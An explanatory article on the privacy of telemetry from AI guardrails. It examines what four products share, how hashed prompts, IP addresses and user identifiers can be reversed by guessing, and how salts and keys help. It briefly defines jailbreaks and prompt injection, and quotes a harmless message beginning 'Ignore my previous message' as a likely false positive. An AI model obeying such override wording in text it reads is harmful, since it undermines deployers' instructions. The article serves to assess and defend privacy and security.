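# Whether hashed or anonymised telemetry from AI guardrails protects user privacy

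## What guardrail telemetry records and who receives it

A guardrail is software that checks the inputs or outputs of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and allows, flags or blocks them. The organisation that runs the chatbot, called the deployer, usually installs a guardrail to guard against two kinds of abuse. In a jailbreak, a user words a request to get around the model's safety rules. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in text the model will read, such as an email or web page, hoping the model will follow them instead of the deployer's.

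Many guardrails also send telemetry to their maker, their operator or a shared pool, recording what the guardrail checked and the result. Pooling these records is useful because, as Munirathinam (2026) argues in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, no single deployment receives enough attack traffic to work out new attack patterns quickly. But a record of a suspected attack also records something a person typed or was reading. Makers usually say they hash or anonymise the records first, and they often present the result as safe to share. Whether it is safe depends partly on which fields leave the deployer and who receives them.

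### From a prompt to a record

For example, a patient might write to a clinic's booking assistant, "Ignore my previous message. My HIV test is on Friday, not Thursday, and please don't ring me at work." A guardrail could well flag this harmless message because its opening resembles the wording of many prompt injections.

The clinic's server receives the message first, together with the patient's account and IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection). The server then passes the text to the guardrail, which may run on the deployer's own machines or on a vendor's servers. CrowdStrike documents a set-up in which a gateway called Portkey sits between the application and the model. Portkey sends request and response data to CrowdStrike's guardrail for analysis, then allows, blocks or redacts it based on the result. A vendor in this position receives the patient's words before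 anyone hashes them, so its privacy promises can only cover what it keeps and passes on afterwards.

SafePrompt, which sells a hosted guardrail, says it runs up to four checks in order. It searches for known attack phrases, then for links and file paths, then has a fast AI model read the prompt, followed by a stronger model. The process stops as soon as one check gives a confident result. The deployer receives a verdict (safe or unsafe), a confidence score between 0 and 1, a list of suspected attack types, the processing time, a request number and a timestamp. In the vendor's sample record, the guardrail flags a prompt as an injection with a confidence of 0.98 after four milliseconds.

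None of those fields contains the patient's words. They are detection metadata, the fields that accompany a verdict. In other products, this metadata can also include the region and the tool the user had open. Some vendors collect little else. Lakera says its logs include the time and length of each request and the result of its analysis. CrowdStrike lets the deployer choose whether to log prompts and responses or only metadata. Trend Micro collects the full prompt through its AI Guard product, and a customer who objects has to uninstall it.

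Metadata alone will not help another deployer recognise the same attack, so pooled telemetry usually includes a substitute for the text. The most common is a hash, a fixed-length value computed from the text. The same text always gives the same hash, and working back from the hash to the text is impractical. SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns any text, whether the patient's message or a whole novel, into 64 characters. Changing one letter of the message gives an unrelated result, so a hash matches only exact copies. Another weakness is that anyone who guesses the text can confirm it by hashing the guess and comparing the two hashes.

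An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Similar texts get similar lists, so a system can match a reworded attack to the original without needing an exact copy. A fingerprint is a shorter code derived from a prompt that also lets a system match similar prompts. *BinaryShield* (Gill, 2025) proposed such fingerprints for exchanging threat intelligence between separate language model services.

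Pseudonymised data carry codes in place of names and other direct identifiers, but someone with additional information can still tie them to a person. If the clinic sends out records about "user 4417" and keeps the list that connects the number to the patient, the records are pseudonymised. Data are anonymous only if nobody can tie them to a person by any means they are reasonably likely to use. A yearly count of flagged prompts across all the clinics in a country would normally pass that test, but a hash of one patient's message or IP address might not.

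### What four products send

The table sets out what the makers of four guardrail products say they share. Their claims come from NVIDIA's *Telemetry* page for its NeMo Guardrails library, prompt-shield's *Security Policy*, SafePrompt's *Network Intelligence* page and the project description of HiveFence (2026).

| Product | What the maker says it shares | What the maker says it leaves out | Can the deployer refuse? |
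|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails 0.22.0 | Software versions, operating system, model providers, number and types of checks, built-in features in use, random session ID, time | Prompts, responses, model names, usernames, IP addresses | Yes, through a setting |
| prompt-shield (policy written for 0.1.x) | In exports for its threat feed, SHA-256 hashes and embeddings | Raw attack text | Yes, the feed is off by default |
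| SafePrompt (hosted service) | Attack category, structural fingerprint, hashed IP address, time rounded to the hour, confidence score | Prompt text, the deployer's own instructions to the model, user identities, raw IP addresses | On paid plans only |
| HiveFence 1.0.0 | SHA-256 hashes of new attack patterns | Raw content | Its description gives no setting |

NVIDIA's telemetry describes the installation, not individual prompts. The library creates a random session ID each time it starts and discards it when the process ends, so two runs by the same deployer have unrelated IDs. It sends one report at the start and another every ten minutes. A deployer can check much of this because the library tries to write a copy of each event to a local file, though it still sends the telemetry if it can't write the copy. The promise about IP addresses covers only the contents of the event. Any server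 receives the address of a machine that connects to it, which here would be the deployer's machine and not the patient's. NeMo Guardrails can also trace individual requests, but only if the deployer switches this on, and the traces go to the deployer's own monitoring system.

This is the easiest of the four claims to believe. The telemetry also differs from the rest because NVIDIA learns how many deployers have switched on jailbreak detection but nothing about any jailbreak, so the data could not help one deployer warn another.

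Prompt-shield, an open-source project, runs on the deployer's machine. It stores hashes and embeddings there and keeps the raw text only if the deployer changes a setting. Its community feed is "pull-only": an installation can download shared signatures, but deployers share their own data only by exporting a file and handing it over. By 2026 the project also had a signed feed from a single publisher. The project's promises about data handling may be out of date, because its security policy still lists 0.1.x as the supported version, while Munirathinam, who develops prompt-shield, was describing version 0.7 in July 2026. The documentation for version 0.3.0 described the exports as "anonymized threat intelligence", which is a strong label for a file of embeddings, since embeddings are designed to preserve a text's meaning.

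SafePrompt's published accounts of what it stores contradict each other. Its network page lists prompt text among the things the company never collects and guarantees that prompt content is never stored. SafePrompt's *Privacy Policy* (2025), last updated in October, states that the company stores the full text of every blocked prompt, along with the client's IP address, for 24 hours, then deletes both and keeps the hashes indefinitely. The *Security & Trust* page, on the same documentation site as the network page, agrees with the policy. The network page itself mentions a nightly job that looks for clusters among recently flagged prompts, which seems hard to do without storing them.

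The policy is the better guide because it discloses more. SafePrompt calls a record "anonymised" once only hashes remain, and it declines to delete those hashes on request because, it says, they contain no personally identifiable information. That claim is the point in dispute. The company does change the hash of each IP address every 24 hours so that nobody can follow one address from day to day. Users of a free-tier deployment cannot opt out, because SafePrompt's *Terms of Service* (2025) require the deployer to contribute its blocked prompts and allow only paying customers to decline.

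HiveFence is an add-on, or "skill", for AI agents, which are language models that can take actions such as reading files or sending messages. When it blocks a prompt, it automatically reports the pattern to a network. Members of the network vote on new patterns, and every connected agent then receives the approved ones. According to the project description, HiveFence shares only SHA-256 hashes, which is the boldest claim among these tools and the one with the least evidence.

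An automated review by ClawHub, the registry that lists the skill, marked it as suspicious with medium confidence and described the hash-only guarantee as "asserted but not demonstrated". The review was published with ClawHub's *HiveFence* listing, which contained instructions but no code to inspect, did not specify where the hashing happens, and gave a reporting address on a personal domain. A separate audit on ClawHub criticised the documentation for omitting what metadata is sent, when it is sent, and how users can stop it.

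HiveFence builds on a scanner called prompt-guard. In the documentation for version 3.5.0 of Prompt Guard, the command for reporting a threat takes a pattern, a category and a severity score, and no hashing step is shown. ClawHub's *Prompt Guard* (2026) audit, from May of that year, found a sample configuration that turns on automatic reporting of serious detections without specifying what the reports contain. The audit examined the published files and did not run the software. This evidence leaves open whether HiveFence sends raw text, though nobody has caught it doing so. Members are supposed to vote on whether a pattern is really an attack, but they can't judge that from a 64-character SHA-256 hash, so either they see more than the hash or they vote without knowing what the pattern is.

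### Why flagged records concern ordinary users

All this would matter less if guardrails flagged only attackers. Simple arithmetic suggests that they mostly flag other people.

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are attacks. Its guardrail catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless prompts. It flags 900 attacks and 9,990 harmless prompts, so about 92% of the resulting 10,890 records concern people who did nothing wrong.

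The share of flagged prompts that are harmless depends heavily on how rare attacks are. If one prompt in ten were an attack, the same guardrail would flag 90,000 attacks and 9,000 harmless prompts, and the harmless share would drop to 9%. Attacks might be that common in a honeypot that researchers set up to attract attackers, but presumably not in a clinic's booking assistant.

The 1% rate in the example above is close to the lower of two rates Munirathinam measured in 2026 when testing prompt-shield on NotInject, a public set of 339 harmless prompts containing vocabulary that attackers use. With only its pattern-matching detectors, the software wrongly flagged 3 prompts (0.9%). With an added detector for reworded attacks, it flagged 13 (3.8%), a rate that would raise the innocent share in the example to about 98%.

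Other detectors' results vary widely on the same prompts. In a comparison published with prompt-shield 0.5.0, PIGuard flagged none of the 339, Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged 15, and a detector from the company Deepset flagged 242, or 71.4%. A competitor ran the comparison, and PIGuard's perfect score is not very surprising because its makers also created NotInject. More importantly, the prompts are deliberately tricky, so a guardrail should do better on everyday traffic, though it may not always. When Munirathinam ran a fuller version of prompt-shield on 20 clean business documents, it flagged 2 of them, but 20 documents are far too few to establish a rate. SafePrompt advertises a false-positive rate under 3% but does not describe the test behind it.

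A correct flag can expose an innocent person too, because the attacker in a prompt injection is often not the user. For example, someone sends an email containing malicious instructions, the recipient asks an assistant to summarise it, and the guardrail rightly blocks the request. The text the guardrail records may include the rest of the recipient's email.

### What an observer could learn, and who might be looking

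Someone who obtains guardrail telemetry might learn what a user typed, in full or in substance. They might instead learn whose prompt a record describes, even if its wording stays hidden, or that a known person sent a known text.

Telemetry can link a person to a text without anyone decoding the hash. An employer might suspect a particular employee of pasting a confidential memo into a chatbot. The employer already has the memo and knows the employee. A record that holds a hash of the memo beside a code for the employee's internet connection could link the two, even if the hash cannot be reversed.

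The vendor is the most obvious recipient, and it receives the full text if it hosts the guardrail. Its suppliers are also recipients. SafePrompt lists several, including Supabase for its database and Vercel for hosting. The language model's provider may also want records, and practices differ widely. In August 2026 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related requests while the content stays in storage that the customer controls or is encrypted under the customer's keys. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer chooses to share more. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that early customers were testing it. Anthropic, by contrast, wanted 30 days of logs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

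Other members of a pool see whatever the pool distributes, and a deployer may know very little about those members. HiveFence lists one address for fetching patterns that await a vote and another for approved patterns. ClawHub noted that the HiveFence skill declares no credentials, though such a network would normally need them. If anyone can join, the feed's readers may include the attackers it is meant to stop and people curious about a particular user.

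An insider, such as an employee of the vendor or the deployer, may have access to information that is never shared outside the company, including any secret keys that protect the hashes. A thief gets whatever is in the database on the day of the theft. Going by SafePrompt's privacy policy, a thief would get up to a day's worth of its blocked prompts in plain text with their IP addresses, plus every attack hash the company has kept.

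Unlike the other recipients, a court can order several parties to hand over their records and then compare them. SafePrompt keeps API logs for 30 days, and its request records include a timestamp and a hash of the customer's access key, which points to the deployer. The deployer's own logs may show which account was active at that moment. Together, the two sets of records could identify the sender of a flagged prompt even if neither names that person.

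## Hashed prompts and how guessing reverses them

HiveFence and prompt-shield say they share SHA-256 hashes. Anyone who has one of these hashes can try to recover the original text by hashing likely texts until one matches.

A dictionary attack guesses from a list of likely texts, while a brute-force attack tries every possible value. Neither depends on a flaw in the hash function, so a stronger function does not help much. The protection comes from the number of texts that could plausibly have produced the hash.

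### How many texts are plausible

The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, examined this problem in a joint paper, *Introduction to the hash function as a personal data pseudonymisation technique* (2019). The Spanish edition, the AEPD's *Introducción al hash como técnica de seudonimización de datos personales* (2019), uses the term "message space" for the set of all texts that someone could put into a hash function. In theory this space is infinite, because a text can be any length. In a real system it is much smaller, because only certain kinds of text go in.

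The regulators' example is a Spanish phone company that stores hashed mobile numbers. With its plus sign and country code, a number takes up 12 characters, or 96 bits, which can hold about 8 × 10²⁸ different values. Almost none of these are phone numbers. All the company's numbers share the Spanish prefix, so only nine digits vary, which gives a billion combinations. Spanish mobile numbers begin with 6 or 7, which reduces the total to 200 million. Spain had fewer than 60 million mobile lines at the time, and its largest operator had fewer than 20 million. Someone who knows the operator and has a list of its numbers therefore has at most 20 million candidates. A desktop computer that computes a million hashes a second can hash them all in 20 seconds.

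The paper distinguishes between the data in a message (here 96 bits) and the information in it, which it measures as entropy. If a message is one of *n* possible texts with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

When all the texts are equally likely, this is simply log₂ *n*, so each extra bit doubles the number of candidates. Twenty million phone numbers come to about 24 bits. (The paper gives 20, which appears to be a slip.)

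When messages come from a small set of possibilities, a hash is a reliable label because two different messages in the set are very unlikely to have the same hash. But the small set also makes it easy to find out which message a hash stands for.

Information stored beside the hash can further reduce the number of possible inputs. If a record contains a hashed phone number and a national identity number, someone can look up the person and rule out most of the candidates. The regulators also mention details that designers could easily overlook, such as the hash's position in a table, its storage date, and server logs from the same moment. Guardrail records contain such details. A hash labelled "prompt injection, clinic booking assistant, Monday morning" has far fewer plausible source texts than the same hash without a label.

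Entropy is an average, so it is a poor measure of safety when some texts are much more common than others. Suppose one prompt in ten comes from a set of 1,000 equally common stock phrases, and the other nine are long messages with 100 bits of entropy each. Guessing those 1,000 phrases would reveal a tenth of the prompts, even though the whole collection has an entropy of about 91 bits, which would make guessing impractical if all prompts were equally likely.

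### Phone numbers, taxi licences and email addresses

To find out which of a new user's contacts already use the service, some messaging apps, including Signal, have sent hashed phone numbers to their servers. *All the Numbers are US* (Hagen, Weinert and colleagues, 2021) measured how well hashing protects the numbers from someone who holds the hashes, such as the app's operator, an insider or a thief.

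The researchers first counted the possible phone numbers. National numbering plans allow about 52 trillion, of which 758 billion are mobile. After filtering these with a Google software library and WhatsApp's registration check, they had 118 billion left, or about 37 bits.

They then compared three ways of finding the number behind a hash. Looking it up in a table prepared in advance took 0.1 milliseconds per hash, but their machine's memory could hold only 6.8% of the full table. Trying every number took about 16 hours for a batch of a million hashes, or 57 milliseconds each. A rainbow table, which stores a compressed form of the full table and recomputes the rest when needed, found over 99.99% of the numbers at 52 milliseconds each. The rainbow table took up 24 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a phone.

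The brute-force search took 15.3 hours for 10,000 hashes and 15.9 hours for a million. The guesser hashes each candidate once and can then compare it with every hash in the collection, so a bigger collection exposes more people with little extra work. The same would be true of hashes pooled from many deployers.

New York's Taxi and Limousine Commission made a similar mistake with far fewer possible inputs to guess. In 2014 a freedom of information request produced records of more than 173 million taxi trips. The commission had replaced the drivers' licence numbers and the taxi numbers with hashes, using an older function, MD5. Vijay Pandurangan, a former Google engineer, looked into one driver who seemed to be doing an implausible amount of business and recognised the driver's code as the hash of a single "0". The "0" was a data error, but from it he could tell how the commission had made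 all the other codes.

Licence numbers have six or seven digits and taxi numbers follow a few fixed patterns, so there were only about 22 million possible values. Hashing them all took less than two minutes, and Pandurangan decoded the entire dataset within an hour. SHA-256 would have failed in the same way. Public sources match licence numbers to drivers' names, so anyone could work out who drove each trip and estimate the driver's income. The commission later republished the data without the hashed numbers or precise coordinates, according to Northeastern University's *Project 4*, a student exercise based on the case.

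Email addresses are more like prompts, because nobody can list every address that might exist. Acar, Englehardt and Narayanan explained in *Four cents to deanonymize* (2018) why hashed addresses were still not private. Only about 5 billion addresses existed, and hundreds of millions of them had already leaked in data breaches. Marketers also sold lists of millions. Even without a list, studies had recovered between 42% and 70% of hashed addresses by guessing from popular names and common patterns. Datafinder, a marketing company, charged four cents to find the address behind a hash and promised a 70% success rate.

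Hackers had a similar success rate with data from Gravatar, a service that displays a user's profile picture on many websites. Gravatar identified its users by MD5 hashes of their email addresses. In October 2020 a researcher published a way to collect this data in bulk, and 167 million hashes, with names and usernames, were soon circulating among hackers. According to Have I Been Pwned's *Gravatar Data Breach* (2021), hackers reversed 114 million of them, or 68%. They presumably failed to recover the other 53 million addresses because those were not on any list the hackers had and did not fit a common pattern.

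Cases like these explain why *The Pitfalls of Hashing for Privacy*, a tutorial, calls hashing "only rarely effective" for anonymising data. They also explain why the FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, objects when companies treat data as anonymous just because it lacks obvious identifiers.

### Search logs hashed word by word

Prompts are text that people write, unlike identifiers such as phone numbers and email addresses, so the closest precedent is an experiment with web searches.

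In July 2006 AOL released over 20 million search queries from more than 600,000 users, with a code in place of each user's name. Journalists soon competed to find the most scandalous queries, and AOL apologised nine days later. In *On Anonymizing Query Logs via Token-based Hashing*, Kumar, Novak and colleagues (2007) examined a possible remedy, in which a search company would split each query into words and hash each word separately. Outside researchers would then see which hashes appeared together in a user's query, but not the words they stood for.

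The Yahoo team took two samples from the company's query logs, a week apart, each with about 3 million queries. They hashed the words in one sample and left the other readable. Then they tried to match each hash to its word by comparing how the hashes were used in one sample with how the words were used in the other.

Word frequencies alone revealed very little. A word's rank varied between the samples, so one could not reliably pair the most common hash with the most common word, the second with the second, and so on. The researchers concluded that matching by frequency alone was hopeless.

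Words that appeared together revealed far more. For example, "Tom" often appears beside "Cruise", and each also appears with its own range of other words. By comparing these patterns, the researchers correctly identified 99% of the 1,000 most common words and 68% of the 16,000 most common, excluding words that had no counterpart in the readable sample. The readable sample also had to resemble the hashed one. In a separate test with a faster version of the method, accuracy on the top 1,000 words was 95% when the samples were a week apart and 70% when they were a month apart.

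The team then checked what someone who knew only the 1,000 most common words could learn about individuals. They found 2,960 search sessions that contained the name of someone who was not famous. In 14 of these, the user had also searched for a word such as "pregnancy" or "cancer", and in 12 for a sexual term. These counts are small for a log of millions of queries, but they come from a very small vocabulary. Searches for celebrities also helped expose ordinary people, because a hash identified as "Tom" from searches for Tom Cruise also stood for every other Tom.

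The method could find only words that appeared in the readable sample and occurred alongside enough other words in the hashed one, so it would miss most street numbers, for example. Some of its errors, such as confusing "furnace" with "fireplace", would hardly have mattered to a snooper, but others were more serious, such as confusing "suicide" with "geometry".

Unlike guessing, this method never computes a hash. A secret key, the usual defence against guessing, would therefore not have stopped it if the company had used the same key for the whole log.

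The result carries over to prompts only if someone hashes them in pieces, because a single hash of an entire prompt contains no separate words to compare. Operators sometimes have good reasons to hash smaller pieces. Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KVCache Cache in the Wild*, studied how often Alibaba's cloud service could save computing time by reusing its work on earlier prompts, which meant finding where prompts overlapped. The company's privacy policy ruled out collecting the text, so its logging software hashed every group of four consecutive tokens (words or parts of words), added a random salt for each log, and replaced the hashes with serial numbers. The records also included the time, a code for the user and a link to the previous message in the conversation. The researchers have published a sample of the records.

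They argue that hashing groups of four tokens protects privacy better than hashing single tokens. This seems plausible, because any particular group of four tokens is much rarer than a single word, and the Yahoo method was less accurate for rarer words. But Kumar and colleagues tested only single words, so their figures do not show how much of a log like Alibaba's someone could recover.

### How long and repetitive real prompts are

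When a guardrail hashes whole prompts, the risk depends on how many prompts are short or common enough to guess. Two large public collections give some idea of this. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations from a free website where people could try different chatbots. Its prompts averaged 69.5 tokens, or roughly 50 English words. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains another million conversations, collected by offering free access to ChatGPT, and its prompts averaged 296 tokens.

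However, the standard deviation of WildChat prompt lengths is 1,609 tokens, more than five times the average, so a few enormous prompts pull the average up and most are probably much shorter. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) found that nearly 60% of WildChat conversations and over 90% of those in LMSYS-Chat-1M contained fewer than 1,000 tokens, including the chatbot's answers. People also write less when searching for something. In *Search Arena* (2025), a collection of conversations with chatbots that search the web, prompts were on average about a tenth as long as those in a later, larger edition of WildChat.

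A guardrail may hash much more than the user's latest message, because the model often also receives the deployer's instructions, the earlier conversation and any documents. *DualMap* (2026) used a real-world log of chatbot conversations with an average input of 12,035 tokens, and a log of requests to tools and agents with an average of 8,596. A long input can still be easy to guess. If a deployer puts the same 8,000 tokens of instructions before every message and an observer knows those instructions, hashing the whole input protects a one-word message no better than hashing that word alone.

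Evidence on how often prompts repeat is mixed, partly because many repeats come from automated traffic. Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024), in *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, wanted to study only prompts that people had entered themselves, so they filtered the 777,000 English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. They removed any whose first message appeared more than three times, and any that seemed to follow a template because they began or ended with the same 25 characters as others. This left 295,000 conversations. One instruction, which asked the chatbot to write a single dot and wait, appeared almost 1,000 times.

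The filter therefore removed 62% of the conversations. That overestimates exact repetition, since many of the removed prompts were only partly alike. *InstCache* (2024) also found many repeated greetings and test messages, such as "hi" and "111", in chat datasets. After discarding conversations with very short chatbot answers, it found minimal repetition.

Some subjects produce more repetition than others. *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads* (2025) reports that a working system could reuse the stored answer to a similar earlier question for 55% of requests to write code, 12% of casual chat and 6% of medical questions. These figures include questions with different wording, so exact repeats must be rarer. In *SemanticALLI* (2026), 194 of 500 test prompts closely resembled an earlier prompt, but none was identical to one. At Alibaba, Wang and colleagues found that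 when a prompt began in the same way as an earlier one, the earlier one had usually come from the same user, and that prompts from different users rarely overlapped.

These studies suggest that most prompts with personal content are hard to guess in full, although none was designed to measure that. But a hash would do little to hide a short, common question such as "Can you get HIV from kissing?" Many people must have typed that exact question into a chatbot, and anyone listing likely health questions would include it.

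The clinic patient's message in the earlier example, about moving an HIV test and not ringing at work, is much safer because no computer could try every plausible message of that length. In a footnote to their paper, the regulators assume that Spanish text has an entropy of 2 bits per letter. If that is roughly right for English too, the message's 100 or so characters contain about 200 bits, compared with 37 bits for all the world's possible mobile numbers.

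A long message is hard to guess only if the writer could have written many other things. Suppose the clinic's app composes the message from a form, and the patient chooses only one of 40 tests and one of 250 working days. The app can then produce only 10,000 different messages, or at most about 13 bits of entropy, however long the standard wording is.

The published reversals described here show that people can reverse hashes of identifiers and of separate words on a large scale, but none involved guardrail telemetry. How much of a real guardrail feed someone could recover would depend on how many short, common or standardised prompts the guardrail flags. The studies of prompt length and repetition covered general traffic, not flagged prompts.

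### Confirming a text the observer already has

An observer who already has the text of a prompt needs only one guess to match it to its hash, so the prompt's length offers no protection. StatsChat's *Slightly too Open Data* (2014), a blog post about the New York taxis, pointed out that someone who knows the exact input can easily check that it matches a hash, even though the input can't be reconstructed from the hash by someone who knows nothing about it.

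An employer who suspects an employee of pasting a confidential memo into a chatbot could hash the memo and compare the result with the logged hashes. A match would be very strong evidence that someone sent the memo, because two different texts practically never have the same SHA-256 hash.

The observer's copy must match the prompt exactly, so typing a question above the memo or correcting a spelling mistake helps protect the employee. But a short, predictable addition, such as "Summarise this:", gives the observer only a few more possibilities to try.

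Companies can also link people's records without knowing the original text. As Acar and colleagues describe, a shop can upload the hashed email addresses of its loyalty-card customers to Facebook, which compares them with its own hashes and shows advertisements to the customers who match. In guardrail telemetry, two records with the same hash almost certainly contain the same prompt. If the prompt is long and unusual, they probably come from the same person, or from people who share a document.

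### Known attacks and small changes

Exact hashes work best for attacks that are already public. Zhao and colleagues found that many of the jailbreak prompts in WildChat were exact copies of ones circulating online. The seven most prominent appeared 9,845 times in total, and one of them, "Do Anything Now", came from 531 different users. Anyone with a copy of such a prompt can identify its hash, but they learn only a text that is already online, and the hash alone does not show which of the prompt's many users sent it.

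That changes if the record includes a code for the user. Several of the seven prompts have names that suggest the user wanted sexual content, so the hash could embarrass a person even though the prompt's text is public. The argument also doesn't cover harmless prompts that a guardrail flags by mistake, which may outnumber the attacks. A deployer could avoid exposing those by sharing only hashes that match known attacks, but then the pool would never include new ones.

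Exact hashes are also easy to evade. Adding a single space to a prompt changes its hash, so the altered attack gets past a guardrail that checks only the shared list. This same sensitivity helps protect long personal messages, because someone trying to recover one from its hash must guess the exact wording.

Kumar and colleagues examined this trade-off in 2007. They reviewed earlier research that used search logs and concluded that hashing whole queries would have made all of it impossible, while hashing each word separately would have allowed most of it. They then showed how much word-by-word hashing exposed. Guardrail makers who want to recognise reworded attacks have a similar reason to share more than an exact hash, so some also share embeddings or fingerprints.

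## Salts, secret keys and hashed user identifiers

Anyone can test guesses against a plain SHA-256 hash. The standard fixes either mix a secret into the input or make each hash slower to compute. Most of them also change which records match, which matters to a pool that shares hashes to find matches.

### What salts, keys and slow hashes change

A salt is extra data that an operator adds to a text before hashing it. The operator can choose a new random salt for every record and store it beside the hash. Two records of the same prompt then have unrelated hashes, so nobody can tell from the hashes that the prompts match or prepare a table of hashes in advance.

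If each record is stored with its own random salt, anyone who obtains the records can still guess the identifiers, but has to start again for each one. Random salts would have forced Hagen and colleagues to run a separate search for every hashed phone number instead of one search for the whole batch. This greatly slows an attack on a large collection, but does little to protect one person whose record an attacker particularly wants to read. Deleting the salts would stop the guessing, but the hashes would then be no more useful than random numbers.

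The members of a pool can all use the same salt to keep their records comparable, which the AEPD treats as a separate technique from single-use salts. Every member then knows the salt and can guess the hashed values as easily as if there were none. Outsiders can't do this unless a member leaks the salt, but if the pool is open to everyone, anyone can get the salt by joining. Alibaba's compromise was to use a separate salt for each prompt log, so that hashes matched within a log but not between logs.

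A keyed hash requires a secret key, typically a random number far too long to guess. Limniotis (2026), in *Cryptographic Foundations of Pseudonymisation for Personal Data Protection*, writes the code for an identifier *id* as H_K(*id*), where H is the hash function and K is the key. Without K, nobody can compute the code for a guess, so a dictionary attack fails even on something as predictable as a phone number. The key holder can't reverse a code either, but can check whether it belongs to a particular person, or to anyone on a list of likely people.

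Van Quathem (2019), a lawyer who summarised the Spanish regulator's guidance, mentions two variations: encrypting the text before hashing it, and encrypting the hash afterwards. In both cases, whoever holds the encryption key can still test guesses.

A slow hash makes each guess take longer. Websites often protect stored passwords with functions such as bcrypt or Argon2, which take far longer to compute than SHA-256. In the regulators' phone company example, hashes that took a tenth of a second each would lengthen the search from 20 seconds to 23 days, the same effect as adding about 17 bits of entropy to each phone number. But a guesser with 100 processors could finish in under six hours, and checking one suspected number would still take only a tenth of a second.

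The operator needs as much computation for each legitimate hash as an attacker needs for each guess. If a hash takes a tenth of a second, a guardrail that handles 1,000 prompts a second would need 100 processors just to hash them.

An operator can also rotate its key, replacing it at regular intervals. Codes made with different keys don't match, which limits how long anyone can follow a person or a prompt. Anyone who keeps an old key can still test guesses against the old codes, but Limniotis points out that nobody can if the operator destroys every copy. New York's taxi commission could have hashed its licence numbers with a secret key and destroyed the key before releasing the trip records, although each driver's trips would still have shared a code.

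| Method | Who can test a guess | Which records of the same text match |
|---|---|---|
| Plain hash | Anyone who has the hash | All of them |
| Random salt stored with each record | Anyone who has the record, one record at a time | None |
| One salt shared by a pool | Every member | All in the pool |
| Slow hash without a salt or key | Anyone who has the hash, at a higher cost | All of them |
| Keyed hash | Whoever holds the key | All made with that key |
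| Keyed hash with a new key each day | Whoever holds that day's key | Those from the same day |
| Keyed hash after the key is destroyed | Nobody | Existing records made with that key |

### Hashed IP addresses

Anyone who has an unkeyed hash of an IPv4 address, the older kind of internet address, can find the address by hashing all 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible addresses and comparing the results. Hagen and colleagues searched 27 times as many phone numbers in about 16 hours. The newer kind, IPv6, allows 2¹²⁸ addresses, far too many to try, but an observer who already suspects a particular address can check it with a single hash.

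SafePrompt hashes each request's source address and looks up the hash in a reputation database, which it builds from attacks across all its customers. If the hash has a history of injection attempts, the guardrail passes the request more quickly to its AI models for further analysis.

Rotating these hashes every 24 hours prevents tracking from one day to the next, but only by someone who has no other information. Within a day, every request from the same address carries the same hash, whichever customer's chatbot received it. Suppose someone uses a clinic's assistant in the morning and a debt adviser's in the afternoon, and SafePrompt flags a harmless message in each. Its database would then hold two signals with the same hash. The company says its signals don't identify the customer, so they should show the hour and the suspected type of attack but not that a clinic was involved. People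 who share a connection, such as a family or an office, also share a hash, so one person's flagged prompts could bring closer scrutiny to the others.

During that day, hashing hides very little from SafePrompt itself, because its privacy policy allows it to keep the raw addresses of blocked requests for 24 hours. Rotation doesn't change the other fields, so if someone sends the same unusual prompt on Monday and Tuesday, the two records have different address codes but may well have the same structural fingerprint.

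SafePrompt's description of its network mentions no key or salt. The same address always gives the same SHA-256 hash unless another input changes, so SafePrompt must be adding something that changes each day. If it adds only the date, anyone who learns the method can recover IPv4 addresses from hashes of any age. If it adds a random secret and deletes it the next day, nobody, including SafePrompt, can test guesses against the old hashes. If it keeps the old secrets, it can still recover the addresses and link hashes from one day to the next. The difference matters because the privacy policy lets the company keep hashes indefinitely.

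If the codes really can't be connected across days, the reputation database can't hold more than 24 hours of history for any address, and an attacker gets a clean record every day. A longer history would require SafePrompt to keep some link between old and new codes.

### User identifiers sent to model providers

A person's IP address changes when they switch from home broadband to mobile data. Model providers prefer a code that stays the same for each user, and they ask deployers to supply it.

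OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but does not require, that deployers send a "safety identifier" with each request. It tells them to "hash the username or email address" to avoid sending identifying information, or to send a session ID if the user has not logged in. It does not mention a salt or key. The identifiers are meant to provide "a stable way to trace activity back to an individual end user". The guide also advises deployers to make users register, perhaps through an existing Gmail or LinkedIn account, so a deployer that follows it will often have an email address to hash.

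The identifier also protects the deployer. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If a deployer's traffic repeatedly reaches a high level, OpenAI sends a warning, and if this continues, usually for more than seven days, it cuts off the deployer's access to the model. With safety identifiers, OpenAI can block a single user instead, which it says it may currently do for suspicious biological or chemical activity. The blocked identifier then gets an error on every future GPT-5 request, and OpenAI says it currently cannot unblock an individual identifier. The ban works only if the user's identifier stays the same, so a deployer that changed its secret key every night would let banned users return the next day.

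Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for sending prompts to its Claude models, describes a similar optional field. The value should be a UUID (a long identifier that software can generate at random), a hash or another opaque code. Anthropic forbids names, email addresses and phone numbers in this field and says it may use the code to help detect abuse.

A random UUID is safer than a hashed email address because only the deployer's own table connects it to an account, so nobody can find the person by guessing. A hashed account number is somewhere in between. Limniotis lists sequential customer numbers among the identifiers that are easy to guess, but someone who recovers the number still needs the deployer's table to find out whose it is. An email address, by contrast, often contains the user's name and identifies them far beyond the deployer's own systems.

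Other companies may already hold the same hash of a user's email address. Adobe tells marketers to hash email addresses with SHA-256 for all the advertising services it lists, and to put them in lower case without surrounding spaces for Facebook. A deployer that formats an address the same way and applies plain SHA-256 will send its model provider the same hash that advertisers use for that person. Anyone with both sets of records could match them without guessing any addresses. The FTC's case against the online therapy service BetterHelp concerned hashed email addresses that the company had sent to Facebook.

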